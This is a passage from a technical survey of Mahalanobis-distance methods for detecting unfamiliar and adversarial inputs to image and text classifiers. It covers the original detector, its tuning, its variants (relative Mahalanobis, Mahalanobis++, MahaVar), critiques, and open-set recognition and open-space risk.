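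Kamoi and Kobayashi found a different mechanism for the Mahalanobis version. In a CIFAR-10 network, the change moved the features of house numbers further than those of ordinary test images, so a very small $\varepsilon$ made the house numbers look more normal, the opposite of the intended effect. With a larger $\varepsilon$ the house numbers overshot. At 0.01 their average distance was well above its starting value, while that of the CIFAR-10 images was still below its own. This overshoot improved detection, but the step did not help for some other networks and datasets. The size of $\varepsilon$ therefore has to suit the inputs one wants to detect.

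The step also makes the detector slow, because it needs a separate gradient for each layer. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) reports that the detector took 1.61 seconds for 128 images with a large network, while the paper's own detector, which runs the network once, took 0.22 seconds.

The Gaussian model also lets a system add new classes without retraining the network. Once the system has rejected enough kangaroos and someone has labelled them, it can add "kangaroo" as a class by computing one new mean and updating the covariance. Lee and colleagues tested this by starting with half of the CIFAR-100 classes and adding the rest one at a time. They scored each method by the area under a curve that plots accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones. The Mahalanobis classifier scored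 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for a softmax layer retrained as classes arrived and 32.9% for Euclidean distance to the class means.

### Results on unfamiliar inputs

Lee and colleagues measured what each component adds for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the abnormal inputs. All figures are percentages:

| Score | Detection rate at 95% acceptance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
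| Softmax confidence | 32.5 | 89.9 |
| ODIN | 86.6 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer only | 54.5 | 93.9 |
| Mahalanobis with the input step | 92.3 | 98.3 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5 | 98.4 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4 | 99.1 |

The plain density score clearly beats softmax confidence but falls far short of ODIN. Either addition alone is enough to beat ODIN, so the additions contribute at least as much to the headline figure as the Gaussian model does. Using several layers helps because shallow features are often better for this purpose than the final ones. This was the case on two other abnormal sets, LSUN (photographs of ten kinds of scene) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes).

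The full detector also beat ODIN and softmax confidence in all 18 combinations of network, training set and abnormal set. The gain was largest for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 with scenes as the abnormal set, where the detection rate rose from 41.2% with ODIN to 91.4%. Most of these tests used abnormal images that were far from the training data, and they did not include the standard near test, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

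The method also kept working when the classifier had few training images or when some labels were random. A reviewer objected in the published NIPS reports that the comparison with competing softmax-based scores was not quite fair, because a badly trained classifier produces bad softmax outputs.

### Results on adversarial examples

For the adversarial tests, Lee and colleagues used four attacks. One takes a single gradient step and another takes many. DeepFool searches for the nearest point at which the classifier's answer changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack optimises for a wrong answer and a small perturbation at the same time. As in the earlier work on kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), pictures with random noise counted as normal during training, and a logistic regression learned from a tenth of the test images how to weight the layers. These are the AUROCs for the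 CIFAR-10 ResNet, in percent:

| Attack | Kernel density and uncertainty | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 81.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Many gradient steps | 82.3 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| DeepFool | 81.1 | 88.5 | 91.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 55.9 | 82.2 | 95.8 |

The difference is largest in the Carlini–Wagner row. That attack also used the smallest perturbations of the four. Its largest change to any input value averaged 0.08, compared with 0.25 or more for the others, and the network still misclassified every altered image.

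In the table's kernel density column, "uncertainty" is the highest softmax probability. Feinman and colleagues had combined density with dropout variance instead, so the 55.9% is not a result for their original detector. Ma and colleagues had obtained higher AUROCs for both density with dropout and LID against the same type of attack, but on a different network. The ranking in the table may hold more generally, but the size of the gaps depends on the set-up.

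The paper is also inconsistent about its results on Carlini–Wagner examples. Its introduction reports an improvement from 82.9% to 95.8% in detection rate at 95% acceptance, but the results table lists 82.2% and 95.8% as AUROCs.

The Mahalanobis score was best in most of the comparisons on the other networks and datasets, but LID was slightly better at detecting DeepFool images with the CIFAR-10 DenseNet (85.1% against 83.4%). The Mahalanobis score was also best on ImageNet, with an 18-layer ResNet and two of the attacks.

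### One score, many tuned detectors

Lee and colleagues used one formula for both kinds of input, but chose $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights separately for each test. To detect house numbers, they tuned on 1,000 house numbers and 1,000 normal images. To detect Carlini–Wagner examples, they tuned on other Carlini–Wagner examples. The main tables cover 18 tests with unfamiliar inputs and 24 with known attacks, so they describe as many as 42 differently tuned detectors.

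A NIPS reviewer argued that someone who already knows what the abnormal inputs look like has an ordinary two-class problem and could simply train a classifier. The reviewer acknowledged that earlier detectors had the same flaw and wanted the field to stop testing this way.

Lee and colleagues did run a stricter test, in which they tuned the detector only on normal images and images altered by the one-step attack. This comes closest to using a single detector for everything. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the AUROCs in percent were:

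| Abnormal input | Tuned on the same kind of input | Tuned on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| Objects (TinyImageNet) | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 98.2 | 82.3 |
| One gradient step | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Many gradient steps | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| DeepFool | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.8 | 91.0 |

Tuning on one attack worked well for the other attacks but poorly for unfamiliar pictures. The detection rate fell from 91.9% to 41.9% for house numbers and from 90.9% to 56.6% for scenes. Presumably the most useful layers for detecting a one-step perturbation differ from those for detecting a house number. The detector still found more of the house numbers than softmax confidence (20.3%) or ODIN tuned in the same way (12.2%). The drop was much smaller with a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the detection rate for house numbers fell only from 90.8%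 to 89.6%.

When Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the test with code based on the original, they got quite different results for detectors tuned on the one-step attack. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet and house numbers, the AUROC was 67.5%, where Lee and colleagues had found 95.5%. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, it was 93.2%, compared with 84.4% in the original. When the detectors were tuned on actual house numbers, the results matched the original ones to within a fraction of a point. So when a detector is tuned without examples of the inputs it is meant to catch, its performance seems to depend partly on the particular network and the particular tuning images.

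Tuning on the wrong kind of unfamiliar picture can be just as harmful. When Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the CIFAR-100 ResNet's detector on house numbers and tested it on scenes, the AUROC was 43.4%, worse than guessing. Tuning on scenes and testing on house numbers gave 92.5%. Techapanurak and colleagues repeated the experiment with about a dozen abnormal sets and found that no tuning set was best for everything. Tuning on scene photographs or pure noise worked well for detecting TinyImageNet objects, while handwritten digits and printed letters worked better for detecting pictures of clothing.

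The layer weights and $\varepsilon$ can also be set without abnormal examples. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, gave all layers equal weight and chose the $\varepsilon$ that most raised the score of normal validation images. With a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the detection rate for images of house numbers barely changed, from 90.8% to 90.6%, but with a CIFAR-100 DenseNet it fell from 82.5% to 43.3%.

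Hsu and colleagues also tried larger images from DomainNet. They trained a network on photographs of 173 classes and tested it on photographs of 172 others. The untuned Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.6%, barely above chance, while plain softmax confidence reached 75.1%. The Mahalanobis score still detected random noise almost perfectly, so success on noise is little evidence that a score can detect photographs of new classes.

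The score can still perform poorly when it is tuned correctly. Techapanurak and colleagues tuned it on photographs of food and tested it on other photographs from the same collection, using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 67.1%, compared with 84.4% for softmax confidence.

Researchers have since handled $\varepsilon$ in different ways. *No True State-of-the-Art?* describes an experiment without abnormal samples that omitted the step because there is "no principled way" to choose its size.

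Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero, as in *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), removes one of the two additions that made the detector outperform ODIN. *MahaVar* (2026) combines the distance to the nearest class with the variance of the distances to all classes. Its standard version still needs abnormal examples to set the balance between the two, although a simple ratio of them did about as well on ImageNet.

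### An attacker who ignores the detector

None of the four attacks took the detector into account, so their searches did nothing to keep the Mahalanobis distance small. In the two-class example, an attack that moves a member of the class at (0, 0) to (2.5, 0.6) fools the classifier, but the detector rejects it at a squared distance of 11.25. An attacker who knows about the detector would aim for (2.5, 0), which gets the same class probability and which the detector accepts at a squared distance of 2.25.

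Lee and colleagues included one test in which the attacker knows the class means and the covariance. They generated pictures by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class, first at the last hidden layer only and then at the end of every block. The pictures looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the chosen class. The full detector still separated them from CIFAR-10 photographs better than softmax confidence, ODIN or LID did, and the input step was particularly useful. Lee and colleagues concluded that the method is robust to such attacks.

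That conclusion goes further than the test allows. The generated pictures did not have to resemble any photograph, so they were not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The experiment did not include the harder case for a defender, such as a photograph of a truck with a tiny perturbation that moves its features close to those of ships at every layer. Lee and colleagues also argued that an attacker is unlikely to know the means and the covariance, because computing them requires information about the training data. But an attacker with a similar set of labelled pictures could probably estimate both.

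One NIPS reviewer expected the adversarial results to be short-lived, but thought the system would be harder to fool than its predecessors because an attacker has to satisfy constraints at several layers at once.

### Richer models of each class

If the classes do not share a covariance, the obvious fix is to give each class its own. Ahuja and colleagues compared three models of the features: Gaussians with tied covariance, Gaussians with a separate covariance per class, and a mixture of several Gaussians per class. A mixture can follow the shape of a curved or hollow cloud of points, which a single Gaussian would cover with one broad ellipsoid.

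With separate covariances, the Mahalanobis distance alone is no longer enough. The logarithm of the density becomes

$$\log p(\phi \mid y=k) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_k + \log\det\Sigma_k + n\log 2\pi\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of features. The determinant measures how widely the class spreads. Without it, a widely spread class would seem close to almost everything, because its large variances shrink every distance.

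Separate covariances also need more data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the last hidden layer of the ResNet that Lee and colleagues used has 512 features. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse, so the distance is undefined. The tied matrix avoids this by pooling all 50,000 images, which is a good practical reason to use it even though the assumption of equal covariances fits badly. Ahuja and colleagues instead reduced the number of features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. They kept enough directions to retain 99.5% of the variance, which sometimes removed up to 90% of the dimensions.

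They scored each layer on its own, with no input step and no weights learned from abnormal inputs, so their experiments are a cleaner test of whether one density score can serve both purposes. These are some of their AUROCs in percent, all for the innermost of the three layers they modelled:

| Training data and network | Abnormal input | Tied | Separate | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | House numbers (SVHN) | 51.1 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
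| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | One gradient step | 80.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Scenes (LSUN) | 84.3 | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| MNIST, small network | One gradient step | 62.6 | 92.0 | 92.0 |

On average, separate covariances raised the AUROC by 1.5 points at the output layer, 6.0 points one layer further in and 9.0 points at the innermost layer. This fits the derivation, which connects tied covariance only with the features that go into the softmax. Mixtures did about as well as separate Gaussians overall, though they did worse in the row for scenes. Ahuja and colleagues suspected that mixtures have too many parameters to estimate reliably from the available images. A follow-up, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020), therefore puts more emphasis on first reducing the number of dimensions, using curved as well as flat subspaces.

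Ahuja and colleagues attacked a network that recognises human activities by adding a border four pixels wide to the video frames, which cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 4.2%. The attack also made the network more confident, so softmax confidence detected it with an AUROC of only 12.0%. Gaussians at the output layer reached 83.2% with tied covariance and 99.4% with separate covariances. The attacker knew all the classifier's weights but did not try to evade the density model.

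## Why the Mahalanobis score works, how it was improved and where it fails

Lee and colleagues derived their score by modeling each class as a Gaussian, with one covariance shared by all classes. The shared covariance fits real features badly, yet the score detects unfamiliar inputs well. Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore asked whether its success depended on the classes, and found that they mattered very little in the networks tested.

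### Where the distance comes from

Every covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors $u_i$, along which the features vary without correlation. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $u_i$. In these directions the squared Mahalanobis distance is a plain sum:

$$D_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\left(u_i^\top(\phi-\mu_k)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

A deviation of 0.3 adds 0.01 to the distance in a direction with variance 9, and 9 in a direction with variance 0.01. Each term averages exactly 1 over the training images, measured from their own class means, because $\lambda_i$ is by definition the average squared deviation in that direction. The last hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 ResNet has 512 features, so the average distance is 512. The nine directions with the most variance contribute 9 of that, less than 2%, and nearly all of the distance comes from directions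 in which familiar images hardly differ.

Kamoi and Kobayashi checked whether those directions help to tell the classes apart. They sorted the directions by variance and trained a logistic regression on some of them at a time. With all 512 directions it classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and with only the first nine it again reached 94.1%. With the other 503 it managed 20.5%. (Ten class means can differ from each other in at most nine directions, so this is less surprising than it looks.)

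They then computed the distance over each part separately. They also tried a "marginal" distance that ignores the labels and fits one Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training images at once:

$$D_0 = (\phi-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (\phi-\mu_0)$$

These are the AUROCs for house numbers, in percent, with the last hidden layer only:

| Distance | Directions | AUROC |
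|---|---|---|
| To the nearest class (original) | All 512 | 93.92 |
| To the nearest class | 9 with the most variance | 88.09 |
| To the nearest class | Other 503 | 94.05 |
| Marginal | All 512 | 93.92 |
| Marginal | Other 503 | 93.94 |
| Euclidean, to the overall mean | All 512 | 89.33 |

Leaving out the nine directions that the classifier depends on does not make the Mahalanobis score worse at detection, and neither does leaving out the labels. Images of house numbers and adversarial examples made in one gradient step both deviate more than CIFAR-10 photographs, even along the directions in which the features of familiar images vary little. Presumably training keeps the features nearly constant along these directions for familiar images but does not constrain them for other inputs.

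The result also held for the full detector, which uses several layers and the input step. Across 18 combinations of network, training set and unfamiliar set, the marginal score's AUROC was never more than 0.8 points below the original's. For adversarial examples, it stayed within 3 points of the original in 23 of 24 tests. The exception was DeepFool on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the AUROC fell from 85.3% to 73.5%. DeepFool stops close to the boundary between two classes, and inputs there might well get ordinary scores under a single broad Gaussian. But the AUROC fell by only 0.7 points for the same attack on a DenseNet trained on the same data, so this is at most part of the explanation.

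If the Mahalanobis score and the softmax use different information, combining them should work better than using either alone. Kamoi and Kobayashi added the ODIN score to the marginal Mahalanobis score, tuned the combination on images of house numbers and tested it on photographs of scenes. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the combination had an AUROC of 96.9%, against 88.1% for the marginal score and 81.1% for ODIN. With the CIFAR-100 ResNet, it did worse than the marginal score alone (56.4% against 76.7%). Adding ODIN also made the detector less robust to attacks missing from its tuning data, which makes sense because an attacker manipulates the softmax output directly.

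### Relative Mahalanobis: subtracting what all classes share

Kamoi and Kobayashi worked mostly with far inputs. For near inputs, the many directions with little variance can make detection harder. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found this in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, using a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images lay further out than the familiar ones along the 120 directions with the most variance, but the two groups had about the same average distance along the rest. Those remaining directions added a large and variable amount to every image's total distance, which hid the difference in the first 120.

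Their repair subtracts the marginal distance from the distance to each class:

$$R_k = D_k - D_0$$

The detector rejects an input if the smallest $R_k$ is too large. Apart from constants, this smallest value is a likelihood ratio that compares how well the best-fitting class's Gaussian fits the features with how well a single Gaussian for all the data does. In directions where the class means coincide, the two Gaussians have the same mean and variance, so their terms cancel.

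A small example shows both the benefit and the drawback. Two equally common classes have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with variance 1 in the first direction and 0.04 in the second. The Gaussian for all the data has mean (0, 0) and variances 10 and 0.04, because the gap between the classes adds 9 to the first variance.

| Features | Possible input | Distance to nearest class | Distance to all data | Difference |
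|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.2) | Ordinary class member | 1 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| (3, 0.6) | Unusual class member | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | Unknown class between the two | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (3, 2) | Something quite foreign | 100 | 100.9 | −0.9 |

The original distance gives the unusual class member and the unknown class the same score. The relative distance separates them easily, but it also rates the foreign input as completely ordinary. Real inputs seldom deviate only in directions that the classes share, so the subtraction rarely removes the whole signal. It does weaken the signal that Kamoi and Kobayashi found useful for detecting house numbers.

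The benefit depends a great deal on how the network was trained. These are some of the AUROCs that Ren and colleagues report, in percent. CLINC is a collection of requests to a digital assistant, some of which fall outside the intents it covers:

| Network | Known data, unfamiliar data | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 |
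| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 |
| Vision transformer, then fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| BERT language model, pretrained only | CLINC | 75.5 | 92.0 |
| BERT language model, then fine-tuned | CLINC | 97.9 | 97.6 |

Most of the features a pretrained network has learned are irrelevant to the known classes. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning on those classes removes many of the irrelevant features, so the subtraction has little effect.

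The plain Mahalanobis distance still performed poorly on DNA sequences after fine-tuning. With BERT, it reached an AUROC of 55.9%, compared with 72.0% for the relative distance. The plain distance can also be unstable during training. In a smaller network trained from scratch on the same sequences, test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7% between steps 50,000 and 500,000, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%, barely better than guessing. The AUROC of the relative distance improved along with accuracy.

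### Mahalanobis++: features of equal length

Another problem with the original score was that on ImageNet it worked very well with some networks and poorly with others that classified just as accurately. One test uses NINCO, a set of photographs that people checked by hand to make sure they contain no ImageNet class. The threshold was set to accept 95% of ImageNet images. The score then detected 68.7% of the NINCO images with a vision transformer that had 84.5% ImageNet accuracy, but only 41.8% with SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy.

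Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced the difference to the length, or norm, of the feature vectors. If the features of a class really follow a Gaussian with many dimensions, their lengths should hardly vary, because the random deviations in so many directions average out. The squared length should stay close to

$$\lVert \phi \rVert^2 \approx \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2$$

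where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. In SwinV2-B the lengths varied far more than this, both within classes and between them. In the vision transformer that detected well, they behaved roughly as a Gaussian predicts.

When feature vectors vary in length between classes, the shared covariance averages over long and short ones. It is then too wide for the classes with short vectors, so a short vector counts as normal in almost any direction. Müller and Hein confirmed that length affects detection by rescaling the features of unfamiliar images, which became easier to detect with longer vectors and harder with shorter ones.

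This also explains why the score often misses uniformly black or single-coloured images, which activate the network only slightly and therefore produce short feature vectors. In 17 tests with simple images like these, the Mahalanobis score failed to flag at least 10% of the images in 10 tests with SwinV2 and in 14 with a network pretrained on images and captions.

The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before doing anything else:

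$$\hat{\phi}(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert}$$

The detector then estimates the means and the covariance from these unit vectors, and it scales the features of new inputs to unit length too. Two images whose features point in the same direction therefore get the same score. On SwinV2-B, this normalization lowered a measure of how far the class variances depart from the shared one from 0.26 to 0.12. The detector passed all 17 simple tests with both networks.

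Müller and Hein compared 16 scores on 44 publicly available ImageNet networks. The table gives detection rates at 95% acceptance, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images. ViM, the best score outside the Mahalanobis family, combines the class scores with the part of the features that lies outside their main directions. "Augreg" is a recipe for data augmentation and regularization.

| Score | Average of 44 networks | SwinV2-B | ViT-L, augreg |
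|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 47.3 | 56.6 | 59.8 |
| ViM | 58.1 | 64.3 | 76.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 57.5 | 58.4 | 79.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 58.2 | 63.1 | 74.8 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 65.1 | 73.3 | 76.1 |
| Relative, unit length | 61.1 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Mahalanobis++ was the best score on 30 of the 44 networks. The improvement was larger on NINCO, averaging 10.9 points. The detection rate there rose from 65.4% to 81.6% with ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network. On the five sets, the rate for one ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method rose from 4.5% to 55.5%, but this is stronger evidence of how badly the original score can fail than of how well the repair works.

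Only three networks, two augreg transformers and an ordinary ResNet-50, did worse with unit-length features. The transformers' feature lengths were already well behaved, so dividing by them discarded information without correcting anything.

In the same experiments, the relative score made detection worse on some inputs. With ConvNeXtV2-B, subtracting the marginal distance raised the detection rate on NINCO from 69.7% to 71.9% but lowered it on pictures of textures from 69.6% to 66.8%. Combining the relative score with scaling features to unit length gave a lower average than scaling alone.

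### Which networks suit the score

The size of these gains depends on the networks tested. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) tested twelve transformers on the same five sets of unfamiliar images. Unit-length features raised the average detection rate from 62.8% with the original score to 64.0%, a gain of 1.2 points compared with the 7.6 that Müller and Hein found. Some of the largest gains in the earlier study came from Swin and ConvNeXt networks, which were not among the twelve. The relative score brought no gain on average, but in a wider set of networks it helped most in pretrained networks without ImageNet fine-tuning, which agrees with Ren and colleagues.

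Janiak and colleagues treat unit length as one setting of a dial:

$$\phi_\beta(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^{\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ scales them all to length 1. The best value differed widely between networks and sets of unfamiliar images, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates the differences in length. To choose $\beta$ without unfamiliar images, the method multiplies two properties of the normal features: their average local intrinsic dimensionality, which Ma and colleagues used to detect adversarial examples, and how steeply their within-class variances fall from the widest direction to the narrowest.

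Across networks, a low product went with good detection. Within one network, however, the rule picks the $\beta$ at the product's turning point, which is often a maximum. The rule raised the average detection rate to 64.7%, only 0.7 points above plain unit length. The product therefore seems more useful for explaining why networks differ than for tuning a particular one.

Their analysis of single directions also shows that Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding does not hold for every network. It held for one vision transformer, which detected best with mainly the low-variance directions. Other networks needed most of the spectrum, and some came close to their best result with only a few high-variance directions.

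A broader comparison supports the same conclusion. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) ranked 22 scores on networks trained in several ways on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and similar sets. It measured the errors that remain as a system rejects more inputs. With a small convolutional network, removing the low-variance directions improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons, whereas in Kamoi and Kobayashi's ResNet the score's success came from those same directions.

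No score was best in every setting. With the convolutional network, scores based on the raw class outputs did best on inputs similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features did comparably well as the inputs became less similar. With fine-tuned transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure the error in reconstructing the features from a few main directions. Mahalanobis++ beat the original in 93% of the comparisons on the convolutional network and in 61% on transformers, but it was rarely among the best scores. On ImageNet it was the best score more often than any other, in 34% of comparisons against 6% for the original. Müller and Hein's enthusiasm is therefore justified for large networks and many classes, but much less so for the small datasets on which the method became known.

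Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would work well from the geometry of the training features alone. This worked when they moved from one convolutional network to another. But on 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlist of scores was about as good as a random one of the same size.

The most direct disagreement concerns how tightly the features of a class should cluster. Long training tends to pull each class towards its mean and to space the means evenly, a pattern called neural collapse. *MahaVar* builds on this. A familiar input should be close to one mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot, while an unfamiliar input should be moderately far from all of them. The score adds the variance, with a weight $\alpha$, to the Mahalanobis++ score:

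$$S(x) = -\min_k D_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_k(D_k)$$

On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the AUROC rose from 87.8% to 88.6%. The variance alone reached only 59.9%, so it is a minor correction to the distance. The gain was smallest for a transformer with 768 features. This fits the theory, because 1,000 evenly spaced means need at least 999 dimensions.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that tighter classes worsened detection, although this account predicts that they should help. Adding CenterLoss, a training penalty on the distance between features and their class mean, improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray attributes the drop to narrower margins between classes and a distorted covariance.

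The drop is small, and it comes from a system that feeds the Mahalanobis distance and two other quantities into a second network. Ray trained that network partly on house numbers, which are also one of the three test sets. The result is weak evidence against tight classes in general, but it suggests that tightening them with a penalty may not have the same effect as the collapse that ordinary training produces.

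### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

All of these repairs assume that an unfamiliar input has unfamiliar features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject this assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier learns features that separate its training classes and need not learn any others. Distance in its feature space therefore measures how unusual an input's features are, and an input from an entirely different distribution can have ordinary features. They consider the whole practice of detecting unfamiliar inputs with such a network misconceived, and they raise a related objection to generative models.

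In their simplest demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. To tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, a network can rely on fur, ears or a living-room background, all of which also appear in photos of dogs. The features of dogs almost completely overlapped those of cats, so a better covariance matrix would not have helped much. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score was 0.537, close to guessing.

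To find out how common this is in larger networks, they took two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet and gave the detector an unfair advantage:

1. They collected the features of ImageNet photographs and of a set of unfamiliar ones.
2. They trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", to tell the two sets apart, with the correct labels.
3. They tested it on features from both sets that it had not seen.

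Even with such labels, which a real detector never gets, the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder sets, such as ImageNet-OOD, which contains new classes in photographs much like ImageNet's. Li and colleagues call the oracle's remaining error "irreducible" because, they argue, no method can recover a difference that the features lack.

That word is a little too strong. The oracle is limited to a flat boundary, while the Mahalanobis distance gives a curved one around each class, so some inputs the oracle missed might still be detectable. The limit is also specific to the network, and another network may have learned the missing distinction.

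In the second part of the experiment, Li and colleagues computed the main directions of the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs together, and used only the best 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them for the Mahalanobis distance. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. The features already contained the information needed to tell the inputs apart, but irrelevant directions obscured it when they were included in the distance.

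Ren and colleagues had identified the same fault, but their remedy uses only familiar data. On ImageNet-OOD, the relative score and ViM performed little or no better than the plain distance, except with the ResNets. The reason seems to be that the useful directions depend on what one wants to detect, so they cannot be chosen in advance without knowing what will turn up. With the smaller transformer, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD worsened detection on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things.

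Another experiment suggests that a better density model does not necessarily make a better detector. Li and colleagues took the Gaussian model of a ResNet-50's ImageNet features and gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean one. At each step, the model fitted the familiar features less well, but detection improved. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's small ResNet, however, the Mahalanobis distance had beaten the Euclidean one by more than four points.

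### What large pretrained networks change

Defenders of the score can reply that the network with three classes is a caricature. A network that has to separate 1,000 classes must learn many more distinctions, and one that first trains on a broader collection learns more still. Müller and Hein's results contain several networks in two versions, one trained on ImageNet alone and one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger set of labelled photographs. The detection rates of Mahalanobis++, averaged over the five unfamiliar sets, were as follows:

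| Network | ImageNet only | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.4 | 75.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 63.8 | 81.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 59.9 | 73.3 |
| DeiT3-L | 60.3 | 69.9 |

In all four cases, pretraining improved results by more than the average gain from unit-length features. The best of the 44 networks, a large transformer with 90.1% ImageNet accuracy, reached 82.3%. Pretraining also improves results on near tests with small images. The fine-tuned vision transformer of Ren and colleagues had an AUROC of 94.4% with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, compared with 74.9% for a network trained from scratch.

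Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. But their argument concerns classifiers trained only on the known classes, so a pretrained network is partly an exception. ImageNet-21k covers so many kinds of object that a network pretrained on it has probably been trained on labeled examples of some "unfamiliar" classes. A hospital or factory whose unusual cases appear in no public dataset cannot count on the same benefit.

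Larger networks have not closed the gap either. Li and colleagues tested twelve networks of increasing size, up to the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. On ImageNet-OOD, that model's oracle was still more than 5 points below a perfect AUROC, and the best practical score was well below the oracle.

High averages also hide how much the detection rate varies with the kind of input. With the pretrained ConvNeXtV2-B, Mahalanobis++ detected 98.7% of the iNaturalist photographs, 77.6% of NINCO and 53.1% of SSB-hard, whose classes were chosen to resemble those of ImageNet.

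## Rejecting unknown classes in open-set recognition

Open-set recognition deals mostly with new classes that look like known ones, which are the inputs the Mahalanobis score failed on most often. The system must also name the known classes. If deer and dogs are known and kangaroos are not, rejecting every kangaroo is of little use if the system also rejects half the deer, or if training the detector has made the classifier confuse deer with dogs.

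AUROC does not measure whether the system classifies images from known classes correctly, because an accepted deer counts as a success even when the system calls it a dog. Open-set researchers therefore often report the F-measure, or F1, which for each class is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of images given that label that belong to the class) and recall (the fraction of the class's images that receive the label). Averaging F1 over the known classes and "unknown" gives one score for both classification and rejection. Unlike AUROC, this score depends on the chosen threshold.

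### Open-space risk

In 2013, Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues first formally defined the problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They started from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a plane as far as possible from both. If the plane separates dogs from frogs and birds, the classifier labels everything on the dogs' side a dog, however far it is from any dog in the training set, so it may well label a raccoon a dog.

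Open-space risk measures this overreach. Let $f(x)=1$ wherever the system assigns the class and 0 elsewhere. Let $O$ be the open space, the region far from the training examples, and let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains both $O$ and the class's training examples. Then

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

is the share of the class's territory that lies in open space.

Suppose there are two features and the training dogs fill a disc of radius 1. If a classifier labels half of a ball of radius 10 as dog, that region has an area of 157, of which only 3.14 is near any training dog, so the risk is 0.98. With a ball of radius 100, the risk is 0.9998. A system that accepts only points within 1.5 of the disc's centre has a risk of 0.56 in either case.

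The same argument applies to a softmax. Its ten regions cover the whole feature space, so at least one has infinite volume, and that region's risk approaches 1 as the ball grows. A confidence threshold does not reliably fix this, because the confidence of a ReLU network tends to 1 far from the data.

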